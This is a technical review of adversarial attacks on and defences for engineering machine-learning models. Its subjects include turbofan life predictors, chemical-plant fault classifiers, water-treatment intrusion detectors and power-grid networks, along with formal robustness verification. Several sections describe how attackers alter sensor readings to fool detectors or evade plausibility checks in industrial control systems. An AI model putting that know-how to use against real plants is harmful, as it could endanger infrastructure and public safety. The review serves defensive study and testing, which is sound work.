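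Roy and colleagues compared differential evolution with projected gradient descent, apparently on 50 cases, since every success rate is a multiple of 2%. On NOMAD, projected gradient descent did better at three of the four budgets, and with ten inputs it succeeded in 82% of cases, against 66% for differential evolution. Differential evolution did far better on POD-DeepONet and S-DeepONet. Testing with only one of the two algorithms would therefore have understated how often attacks can succeed on at least one surrogate, so the published success rates are best read as lower bounds.

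For the random baseline, Roy and colleagues gave each test case 50 random changes within the same limits. The rates match whole numbers of test cases, so a case apparently counted as a failure if any of its 50 draws passed the threshold. The low rates show that random changes rarely cause failures, but the search could try far more changes, up to 18,000 candidates per case with three inputs. If one random change in 5,000 caused a failure in every case, 50 draws would find a failure in 1% of cases and 18,000 draws would find one in 97%. These figures are close to the published 1.0% and 94.5%, so an equally long random search might have done nearly as well.

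The baseline also spreads its changes over all 102 inputs. When it may change only one input per draw, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 draws changes the inlet velocity. An operator worried about a worn velocity meter needs a baseline that adds random errors to that reading alone, which could easily give a higher failure rate.

### Remaining life of aircraft engines

Mode and Hoque (2020) used NASA's simulated records of turbofan engines, in which 14 of the 21 sensors vary over an engine's life. They trained a convolutional network (CNN) and two kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU) to predict how many operating cycles an engine has left. The recurrent networks took in the last 80 cycles of readings, or 1,120 numbers. They tested the networks on the 37 engines with at least 150 cycles of data.

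They measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, so large mistakes count heavily.

| Network | Error on clean data | Rise under FGSM | Rise under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 cycles | 231% | 394% |
| LSTM | 5.83 cycles | 234% | 451% |
| GRU | 5.77 cycles | 194% | 446% |

After the iterative attack (BIM), the typical error was between 31 and 39 cycles. For one engine, the attacked GRU predicted an almost constant remaining life for the first 129 cycles. Mode and Hoque point out that a maintenance engineer could take this as a sign of a healthy engine and do nothing.

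Both attacks could shift every reading by up to 0.3 "on a normalized scale", which Mode and Hoque describe as stealthy. They do not explain how they normalised the data. If they scaled each sensor to run from 0 to 1, then 0.3 is 30% of its full range. A sensor that drifts steadily across its range as the engine wears would take about a third of the engine's life to move that far, so the attack might cause even an exact model to make a wrong prediction. If they standardised the readings, the shift is only 0.3 standard deviations, which is much smaller. They give 1.4 as the largest permissible shift, citing work on other time series. This would exceed the whole range on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that they standardised the readings, but they may just have copied the figure from the earlier work.

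The paper does not compare its searched changes with random ones at the same budget, although the researchers' earlier work was on random sensor noise. In a weighted sum with 1,120 equal weights, a searched change would move the prediction about 33 times as far as a typical random one. Without the comparison, readers cannot tell how close these networks come to that ratio.

Work on adversarial attacks soon extended from machine prognosis to diagnosis. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) covers models that identify a machine's fault from its vibration and reports that attacks easily made them misclassify the signals.

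### Attacks made for another model

The attack on XGBoost described earlier used inputs made for a network that imitated it. Mode and Hoque tested whether attacks also carry over between models trained separately, by feeding the inputs made for each of their three networks to the other two. Across the six source-target pairs, transferred BIM attacks caused between half and 86% of the extra error that a direct attack caused. For example, BIM inputs made for the CNN raised the GRU's error from 5.77 to 24.12 cycles, compared with about 31.5 for inputs made for the GRU itself.

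With the heat-exchanger surrogates, by contrast, one-input attacks made for S-DeepONet passed the 30% threshold 83% of the time on S-DeepONet itself, but only 2–6% of the time on the other three. Roy and colleagues conclude that combining several surrogate designs would be a natural defence.

The evidence for that is weak. Attacks made for the other three surrogates passed the threshold on their own targets only 9–13% of the time, so their failure to transfer means little. Attacks made for MIMONet worked twice as often on S-DeepONet as on MIMONet itself. The published percentages are consistent with samples as small as 8 attacks for MIMONet, 11 for NOMAD and 17 for POD-DeepONet. The S-DeepONet figure is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where one-input attacks on it succeeded in only 17.1% of cases.

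The two studies plausibly differ because of what their models have in common. The three engine networks all learned to estimate wear from the same drifting sensors, so an attack that imitates or hides the drift should mislead any of them. S-DeepONet's weakness comes from reading the heat flux in order, which the other surrogates do not do. Combining designs, as with averaging retrained copies, therefore helps only against weaknesses specific to one model. An attacker who knows about the combination can also search for inputs that fool every model in it.

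### Fault classifiers in chemical and steel plants

A fault classifier takes in readings from across a plant and names the fault, if there is one. Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, allowed their attack to change only one variable, an L0 budget of one.

Researchers tested a one-variable attack on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant often used to compare fault detectors, and on a dataset of faults in steel plates. On the chemical plant, its success rate came close to that of the best white-box attack of its type, which changed every variable. On the steel plates, the one-variable attack did better. Limiting an intruder to one sensor may therefore do little to protect a plant that has dozens.

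The comparison depends on how far each attack could move the readings, which is not in the abstract. An attack that can set one variable to any value may be more effective than one that can change all of them slightly, even if the classifier is not especially fragile. Some faults may also show up mainly in one reading, and then part of the error is propagated input error.

Zhuo and colleagues also tried to hide their changes from engineers, who often reduce many readings to a two- or three-dimensional plot and look for points that stand out. The attack uses a Jacobian matrix to choose a variable whose change will not be visible in such a plot. This tests plausibility more concretely than most studies do, but it covers only one way of looking at the data. A simple limit on how fast each sensor's reading can change might still expose the alteration.

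They defend the classifier by training it on one-variable attacks. The abstract reports that this protects well against the same attack and also makes the classifier more accurate. The abstract does not mention attacks that change two variables, so the protection may be narrow. A broader benchmark on the same chemical plant, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, tested three networks against six kinds of attack and tried five defences. It found the networks highly vulnerable, so the one-variable result is less likely to be peculiar to one classifier or attack.

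### Water treatment and power

In 2019 a former employee of a Kansas water district used a login that nobody had cancelled to turn off its disinfection process remotely. Operators can train a model to recognise such intrusions from the plant's readings, but an intruder may then try to alter the readings. Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, tested such alterations on a simulated plant in which hot water stands in for chlorine.

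Their detectors used four inputs: water temperature, tank level, cold-water flow and cold-water pump voltage. The researchers tested them on 24,000 records, about half from simulated intrusions. The table gives each detector's AUC for distinguishing intrusion records from normal ones.

| Detector | Clean data | Under FGSM | Under JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.703 |
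| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.743 | 0.72 |

JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes only the most influential inputs, while FGSM changes all four. FGSM left logistic regression worse than guessing. Moradpoor and colleagues conclude that the neural network is the more resistant detector because its accuracy fell more slowly as the attacks grew. Under JSMA, however, the neural network's AUC fell by 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for logistic regression, which removed most of the neural network's lead on clean data.

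The perturbation budgets are hard to judge. The researchers scaled each input from 0 to 1 and used FGSM shifts of 0.05 to 0.3, but they do not state which shift produced the AUC figures. They limited JSMA to a tenth of the inputs, which is less than one input because there are only four. They also give no results for random shifts of the same size. Logistic regression scores each record with a weighted sum, and with four inputs an adversarial change can move that sum at most about twice as far as a typical random change of the same size. Much of the damage to the logistic regression detector may therefore come from the size of the shifts, in which case badly calibrated sensors could do similar damage.

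FGSM also does not account for the links between the four readings. It can raise the reported flow while lowering the voltage of the pump that drives it, or make the tank level appear to fall when more water is entering than leaving. A water-balance check might catch some of these records even if the detector missed them. The same study also tested poisoning by flipping up to 70% of the training labels.

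In one of the attacks on power systems that Moradpoor and colleagues review, researchers altered the outside data that a power-grid controller received, such as electricity demand, and measured the change in the cost of running the system. The cost rose by 8,500% on average, though a percentage that large may partly reflect a very low starting cost. Cost is a more useful measure of harm than prediction error because an operator can much more easily weigh it against the price of better sensors or a backup controller.

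## Retraining models against the attacks and testing them again

Adversarial training, one of the most widely used defences, attacks a model during training and trains it on the inputs that fool it. Researchers have tried it on damage detectors and surrogates, with large gains for both. It is less clear how much of the gain would remain under a new attack designed against the retrained model.

### An attack inside the training loop

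Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the total error on the training data as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces each case's error with the worst error within the perturbation budget:

minimise over θ: the sum over training cases i of [ max L(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ) ],

where x′ᵢ ranges over all inputs within the budget around xᵢ. The maximum is an attack and the minimum is ordinary training, so a training round has three steps:

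1. Take a small group of training cases.
2. Attack the current model to find a harmful perturbation for each case.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the perturbed inputs.

Suppose the invented strength model predicts 28 + 6c − 5w + 4t MPa, where c, w and t are the standardised cement, water and temperature. One training case has c = 0.5, w = 0, t = 0 and a measured strength of 30 MPa, but the model predicts 31. With a budget of 0.1 per input, the attack changes the inputs to c = 0.6, w = −0.1 and t = 0.1, which raises the prediction to 32.5 and the error from 1 to 2.5. A gradient step on the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, then changes the model to 27.5 + 5.7c − 4.95w + 3.95t. This step shrinks all three sensitivities, whereas the same step on the original case would have shrunk only the cement sensitivity.

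Retraining keeps the measured strength at 30 MPa for every altered reading, as if each one were false. It therefore also makes the model respond less to real changes.

Searching for attacks takes up most of the computation in retraining. A 20-step search adds 20 gradient calculations to each update, so training takes about 21 times as long, while a one-step search roughly doubles the time. Neither search is guaranteed to find the worst-case perturbation, and the model learns to resist only the perturbations the search finds.

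### Damage detectors trained with circle loss

*Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* also used circle loss, which acts on the numbers that a network computes just before its output. It penalises pairs of records from the same damage state if these numbers differ, and pairs from different states if they are similar. Pairs furthest from their target get the most weight. This is meant to keep records away from the boundaries between states, so that a perturbation must move them further to change the predicted state.

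The researchers used the Los Alamos frame and a 1:20 scale model of a bridge. They towed a 0.3 kg car across the bridge and recorded the motion with 18 accelerometers, first with the bridge undamaged, then with one crack, two cracks and two larger cracks. They trained on a mixture of FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner examples. The table gives the percentage of records classified correctly under white-box attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.003 for the bridge and 0.1 for the frame. The AdvGAN attack uses a trained network to generate the perturbations.

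| Attack | Bridge, before | Bridge, after | Frame, before | Frame, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.51 | 96.98 | 99.60 | 95.88 |
| FGSM | 38.14 | 86.98 | 13.76 | 77.18 |
| BIM | 26.75 | 81.08 | 6.53 | 76.47 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.19 | 25.22 | 0.00 | 55.47 |
| AdvGAN | 71.31 | 93.85 | 41.12 | 84.29 |

An intruder can choose the attack, so the lowest figure in each "after" column matters most. For the bridge, that is 25% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, even though a fifth of the adversarial examples used in training came from that attack.

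On the bridge, circle loss accounts for only about 3 of the 54 points gained under BIM, since the same mixed training without it reached 78.29%. On the frame, the full method beat training on PGD examples alone by 30 points under Carlini–Wagner. But the PGD-trained model had not been trained on Carlini–Wagner examples, so the mixed training may explain much of that gap.

The accuracies may also be too high, because a model can learn to resist attacks on records it trained on and still fail on new ones. The paper gives the clean accuracy of the original models "on the entire dataset", 70% of which was training data. The frame results under attack also appear to include training data, since most of the percentages match a whole number of correct predictions out of all 1,700 records, and many cannot match a whole number out of the 510 held out.

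A literature search found no later attempt to break these models. CEA-List's *SHM* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on a monitoring system, a different threat in which a trigger activates behaviour that someone has hidden in the model. Training against evasion is not designed to remove that behaviour.

### A surrogate that learns the right response

In their April 2026 study of Burgers' equation, Roy and colleagues ran the solver on every perturbed training input instead of keeping the original answer. Their surrogate takes the starting velocity at 64 points around a loop and predicts the velocity one time unit later. The attack adds a smooth bump, up to 0.3 high and about 20 points wide, where it increases the surrogate's error most.

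The defence has two parts. The first, active learning, starts with 50 simulations and adds 20 at a time. In each round, a differential evolution search finds the bumps that cause the current model's largest errors, the solver computes the true outcomes for similar inputs, and the model trains on the results. At least 30% of each new batch has no bump, and that share rises if the error on clean data increases. The second, input denoising, compresses the 64 inputs into 32 numbers, expands them again and blends the result with the original. Every version was allowed 600 simulations.

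| Training | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps added | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Denoising only | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning only | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Both | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Retraining with random perturbations alone removed most of the error under attack, and choosing the perturbations by search cut the remaining error by more than half. Denoising also helped, with or without active learning.

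In the last row, the reported worst error (0.83%) is lower than the clean error (1.21%). On the same test cases, the true worst error can't be lower than the clean error, because the search may choose a bump of height zero. Either the search missed worse inputs or the two errors came from different cases.

Bumps of this size noticeably change the true solution, so a large change in the prediction is not necessarily a fault. Roy and colleagues argue that it must be, because they say the true solution barely changes when the bump is added. But by their own account, a height of 0.3 is 30–60% of the usual peak. Burgers' equation on a loop moves and spreads velocity but keeps its total the same, so the bump's whole area, about 0.37, remains at the end. Spreading alone would lower its peak only from 0.30 to about 0.22.

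The measured errors are still valid despite this objection, because the solver's answer includes the bump, but the denoising explanation fails. If the denoiser filtered out the bump, the surrogate would predict the solution without it and be wrong by far more than 2.64%. The denoiser must therefore let most of the bump through, and its benefit probably comes from something else, such as the extra layers fitting the data better.

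Roy and colleagues also present the bump as a model of sensor noise or calibration drift, but in that case a surrogate that correctly tracks the bump will carry the false reading into its prediction.

They also acknowledge that each result comes from a single training run, and that the same kind of search found both the training and test bumps.

### Why the repaired model needs a new attack

Repairing a model changes it, so the old attack may fail only because it no longer suits the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends an adaptive attack, which the tester builds after the defence is final, with full knowledge of it and no restriction except the threat model. The paper likens this attack to held-out test data. If the developers change the defence in response to the attack, they need a new one.

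Defences have a poor record in such retests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that an early study evaded all ten of the detection methods it examined, and that a 2018 study broke seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Developers had already tested almost all of these thirteen with their own adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak.

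One of the thirteen defenses, ME-Net, deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs it before classifying it. Its developers' attack left it with 35% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, so that the attack no longer depended on a single one, and accuracy fell to 15%. A version that also used adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, although adversarial training alone gives the same network over 40%. Adding ME-Net had therefore made the adversarially trained model less robust, while the original test had shown an improvement. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak.

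Mixup Inference, another of the defences, averages a model's predictions over blends of the input with other images. Its developers measured about 57% accuracy under their own adaptive attack. An attack that computed gradients through the blending step reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

A defence can keep some of its protection under an attack designed to evade it. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which presents a defence for an image model, reports that accuracy fell from 39.6% to 27.2% when the classifier and its built-in detector were attacked together. Without the defence, accuracy was 0.3%. Putting more weight on evading the detector raised accuracy to 34.7%, so a badly tuned adaptive attack would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

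Standard sets of attacks help catch weak tests. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models with good published results did much worse under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and needs no tuning. But Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace an attack tailored to the defence.

Neither engineering study has passed such a retest. For the circle-loss models, a tester could take a record of the damaged frame and search for a change that makes the model's internal numbers match those for an undamaged record. Circle loss is supposed to keep these numbers apart, and Tramèr and colleagues found that matching internal numbers defeats many detectors. For the surrogate, a tester could follow gradients through the denoiser, or use two bumps or a narrower one.

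### Lost accuracy and narrow protection

On the frame, retraining lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points, or about 63 more wrong labels among 1,700 records. The paper doesn't report how many of these errors were missed damage. An owner might accept the loss in return for protection against attacks if most of the errors confused one degree of damage with another. But if the model now labels light damage "undamaged", retraining has made it worse at detecting damage, its main job, even when no one is attacking it.

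The excessive insensitivity described earlier is most likely for light damage. If an undamaged record and a slightly damaged one differ by no more than 0.15 in any entry, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 requires the model to assign two different labels to the record halfway between them. Developers can check for this before training by measuring how close records from different damage states are to each other. After training, they should report missed damage separately for each level of damage.

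Active learning roughly halved the surrogate's error on unperturbed inputs. The training data contained the correct output for each perturbed input, so the surrogate could become more robust without losing accuracy. This approach is preferable when engineers have a solver and the threat is a real change in conditions.

Protection also weakens outside the conditions used in training. When the perturbation budget for the bridge rose from 0.003 to 0.005, the retrained model's accuracy under BIM fell from 81% to 57%. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026), a review of 50 studies of connected industrial systems, reports a smaller decline, from 92% to 84–86%, for a model trained with added noise.

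Retraining a model against one kind of attack can make it more vulnerable to another. The circle-loss study also trained a bridge model on one-step examples only. Its accuracy under FGSM rose from 38% to 84%, but its accuracy under AdvGAN fell from 71% to 66%. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, describes this as a general weakness of defences, which target particular attacks and typically do not resist others.

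Retraining against the attacks did make the model more resistant to random noise. With Gaussian noise of one standard deviation on the frame's scale, the original model scored 84.8% and the retrained one 92.8%. This may be the study's most useful result for owners who worry more about worn sensors than sabotage.

### Checking the inputs

An input check is meant to catch false readings before the model uses them, and it can sharply reduce how much an attacker or a faulty sensor can change the model's input.

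Suppose the strength model's software accepts any curing temperature from 5 to 35 °C. If the true temperature is 20 °C, a false reading can be 15 °C too high, which raises the predicted strength by 12 MPa. A second thermometer reduces this error if the model uses the average of the two readings and an alarm goes off when they differ too much. If each thermometer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of 0.42 °C, and an alarm set at three times that value goes off at about 1.27 °C. Someone who controls one thermometer can then shift the average by only 0.64 °C without setting off the alarm, which changes the predicted strength by about 0.5 MPa. No retraining could achieve this without making the model almost insensitive to temperature.

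Comparing the two thermometers every minute would produce about four false alarms a day from random error alone. The check also fails if both thermometers drift together or if an intruder controls both.

A physical consistency check can replace a duplicate sensor. In a heat exchanger, the heat entering through the wall should equal the flow rate times the fluid's heat capacity times its temperature rise. But the attacks described earlier alter only a few flux readings and add little to the total heat, so only a very accurate heat balance would reveal them. Comparing neighbouring readings would work better.

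Damage detectors need more care, because damage also makes sensors disagree and pushes readings out of their normal range. A check tuned on an undamaged structure may therefore reject the records that show damage. When a check fails, someone should inspect the sensor and the structure, and the software should not discard the record without notice.

Some checks are themselves learned models. Alsaidlani and colleagues describe RADIANT, an intrusion detector for industrial control systems that uses the errors three networks make when reconstructing each input. It needs no adversarial retraining, and its F1 scores under two black-box attacks were 91.4% and 85.9%, with false alarms below 1.5%. Another detector in the review fell from 98.1% to 43.6% when the attack changed. The review finds that studies report the strongest protection from detection and layered defences, but these need the most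 computation. Adversarial training takes less computation to run and gives moderate gains against specific attacks. The studies did not use a common set of attacks, so this ranking is tentative.

An attacker's search can also fool a check that uses only the attacked signal. Tramèr and colleagues tested a speech system that transcribed the start of a recording separately and compared the result with the full transcript. When they included this comparison in their search, the median distortion needed rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536. But the search cannot alter the reading of a second thermometer on separate wiring that the attacker cannot reach.

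Engineers can combine checks with retraining by setting the checks first, finding the largest changes that still pass them, and retraining the model against changes up to that size. The final adaptive attack should then target the model and its checks together.

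## Mathematical proofs of robustness

A search can prove that a model fails, but not that it is safe. A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can cause the defined failure. Such proofs are possible because a trained model is a known formula, so a program can calculate what it does to a range of inputs at once.

### Interval bounds on a small network

Suppose a network takes two readings, a = 1.0 and b = 0.5, and its output must not exceed an alarm limit of 0.4. Either reading may be off by 0.1, so a lies in [0.9, 1.1] and b in [0.4, 0.6]. The network has two hidden units:

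h₁ = ReLU(2a − b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b), output = h₁ − h₂.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. At the original readings, both hidden units equal 1.5, so the output is 0.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values:

1. 2a − b lies between 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8.
2. a + b lies between 1.3 and 1.7.
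3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. The output lies between 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5 and 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5.

The upper bound of 0.5 is above the limit, so this calculation can't prove that the network is safe. But no pair of readings produces 0.5, because the first unit reaches 1.8 only if a is 1.1, and the second falls to 1.3 only if a is 0.9. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they could receive different values of a.

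Since both units stay positive, the output simplifies to (2a − b) − (a + b) = a − 2b, whose exact range is −0.3 to 0.3. This proves that the output never exceeds 0.4. The first attempt failed to prove this only because its bound was too loose.

The looseness tends to grow with every layer, so most tools carry linear formulas through the network instead of pairs of numbers. On the small network this gives the exact answer. In larger networks, some units can be positive for some inputs and zero for others, and the tool has to approximate them. If the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, for example, the tool can bound the ReLU from above with a straight line that rises from 0 at −1 to 3 at 3. At an input of 0, the line allows an output as high as 0.75, although the true output is 0.

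Tree models allow a similar calculation. For a single tree, a program can find the exact range of predictions by listing every leaf that the input range reaches and taking the highest and lowest predictions among them. Averaging the extremes of 500 trees gives a valid but loose bound, because there may be no single input that reaches all those leaves.

### Bracketing the worst case

A search gives a lower limit on the worst case, and a proof gives an upper limit. If a short search on the small network tries a = 1.05 and b = 0.42, it finds an output of 0.21. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 0.5, so the largest possible output is between 0.21 and 0.5. A fast gradient sign step moves a to 1.1 and b to 0.4, which raises the lower limit to 0.3.

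Splitting the range of a lowers the upper limit on the output. If a program cuts the range at 1.0 and repeats the interval calculation, the output is at most 0.3 in the lower half and at most 0.4 in the upper half. The network now passes, but with no margin. Cutting the range into four lowers the limit to 0.35. This method is called branch and bound. The program calculates a bound for each piece, discards the pieces that are certainly safe, and splits the others again.

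### Exact methods and their cost

Fixing each ReLU in a network as either "on" or "off" leaves a linear problem, and a standard solver can find the worst case quickly. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is a 91-digit number for 300 units.

Mixed-integer programming leaves the choice to the solver by giving each unit a variable r that must be 0 or 1. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, used this method on power-grid models. For a unit whose incoming number z lies between −1 and 3, the output h has to satisfy

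h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 3r, h ≤ z + (1 − r).

Setting r to 1 forces h to equal z, and setting r to 0 forces h to be zero. If z can only be positive, as with both units in the small network, r has to be 1 and the solver doesn't have to try both values. Tight bounds on z therefore make exact methods faster. A larger budget usually makes them slower, because more units can switch between on and off.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst cases. Practical tools rely on most cases being easier.

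### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues built the Reluplex solver to check ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system issues one of five instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored the instructions in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can't rule out a wrong instruction between the simulated cases.

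Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It lets some units temporarily violate the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time, splitting a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only after repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to resolve the rest.

They checked ten properties. They proved that all 42 networks concerned never return "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with another aircraft directly ahead. They proved another property, about aircraft that are far away and much slower, for 41 networks and ran out of time on four, after about 110 hours of computing. For one property, an 11-hour run produced a counterexample, an input on which the network's instruction disagreed with the table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

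Katz and colleagues also tested robustness around five inputs. For one of them, Reluplex found an adversarial perturbation at a budget of 0.05 and proved that none exists at 0.025, so the largest safe budget lies between the two. For another, the proof took six seconds at a budget of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

Later researchers turned the ten properties into a standard set of 186 checks. By 2026, three tools could each complete all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check, including those for the one property that Reluplex could not settle on any network. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware. The properties held in 139 checks and failed in 47.

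### The 2026 verification competition

These newer results come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). The organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each case. The main track had 3,373 cases in 24 sets of problems. A year earlier, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported 16 sets.

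The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 cases, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The table gives its results on networks of different sizes.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
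| Power flow in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network, VGG16, was not the hardest to verify. Some of its cases allow only one pixel to change, whereas the transformer cases allow every pixel to, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Saying that a network with 138 million parameters was verified therefore means little without the perturbation budget.

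The competition also included a deliberately simple tool that runs projected gradient descent and then calculates linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Ordinary searches therefore find most of the failures in these problems, and more elaborate methods are needed mainly for proofs. But in one set of 60 cases, the developers hid counterexamples that gradient searches tend to miss. The simple tool found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

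Undecided cases can also make it unclear which of two models is more robust. Ladner and colleagues describe two image classifiers, one wider than the other, which a verifier checked on 10,000 images each. It certified the correct label for 66.0% of images on the narrower network and timed out on 6.6%. On the wider network, it certified 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The true share of images whose label is both correct and robust is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. The wider network could be more robust even though fewer of its images were certified.

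### Aircraft parts and power grids

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied the three networks that predict the remaining life of a mechanical part. Some of the cases test robustness when 2 to 16 readings change by 5–40%. Others test whether the prediction moves in the right direction as readings shift, which can catch a model that responds the wrong way to wear. A third kind requires the prediction to stay within a stated range for given input ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 cases, so exact verification is practical for models of this size. The published totals don't separate the three kinds of case, so they don't show how many of the 17 violations were failures of robustness.

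The power-flow networks predict how a grid should meet demand at every point. Developers added calculations to each network that measure how far its prediction violates physical and operating limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line. The verifier then searches for the worst violation over a range of demands. The limits still apply when demand changes, so the verifier doesn't have to compare a perturbed prediction with the original one.

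The developers had chosen budgets and tolerances at which a simple gradient search found no failures. α,β-CROWN found violations that this search had missed in 6 of the 69 cases, proved 62 cases safe, and left one undecided.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis studied a different task, classifying a grid's operating point as safe or unsafe. They used test grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. For a point that the network labels safe, their solver finds the smallest difference between the "safe" and "unsafe" scores, computed as safe minus unsafe, over all perturbations within the budget. If this difference is above zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the label. If the label does change, they calculate the perturbed point's true label before counting the change as an error. On the 9-bus grid, they retrained the network on the adversarial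 examples they found and report that both accuracy and robustness improved.

If the input ranges include combinations that no power grid could produce, a proof still holds for the realistic inputs, but a counterexample may be one of the impossible combinations. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) describes a way to include the grid's physical equations in a form that modern verifiers accept.

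### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the model's internals. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on every noisy copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label can't change under any perturbation with an L2 size below

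R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input, and p, which must be above one half, is the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

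The proof uses the least robust classifier that would give the same p, which has a straight boundary between the labels. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 2.33σ, or 0.58, from the input. A shift of that distance can put the input on the boundary, where only half of the copies get the original label. After any smaller shift, the original label still has a majority. The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it also applies to tree models and very large networks.

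For a vibration record with 1,640 numbers, an L2 radius of 0.58 covers a shift of 0.58 in one number, but only about 0.014 in each number if they all shift equally.

The guarantee is statistical because p is estimated from samples. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get the top label, the true p could be lower than 0.99, and its lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.976, which reduces the radius to 0.49. With the same share of 100,000 copies, the radius is 0.57. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong, so certifying 1,000 records this way would produce up to one wrong certificate on average.

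Smoothing also reduces accuracy and takes time. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, one smoothed classifier labelled 67% of images correctly and had certificates at a radius of 0.5 for 49%. The version that did best at a radius of 3 labelled 44% correctly and had certificates at that radius for 12%. Each certificate took 110 seconds. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the operator has to classify many noisy copies of the input for every prediction in service. If the vote is too close, the procedure gives no answer, and Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can cause this with a perturbation slightly smaller than the radius.

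Regression needs a different guarantee because there is no top label. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that most work on smoothing assumes the model's outputs are class probabilities. One solution is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether predicted strength is below the 30 MPa needed to remove the props. The invented strength model predicts 24.9 MPa for one batch. With σ = 0.25, about 99% of noisy copies have predictions below 30 MPa, so the median prediction stays below 30 MPa for any perturbation up to 0.58. The original model's prediction reaches 30 MPa at exactly this distance, because the formula is exact for a weighted sum.

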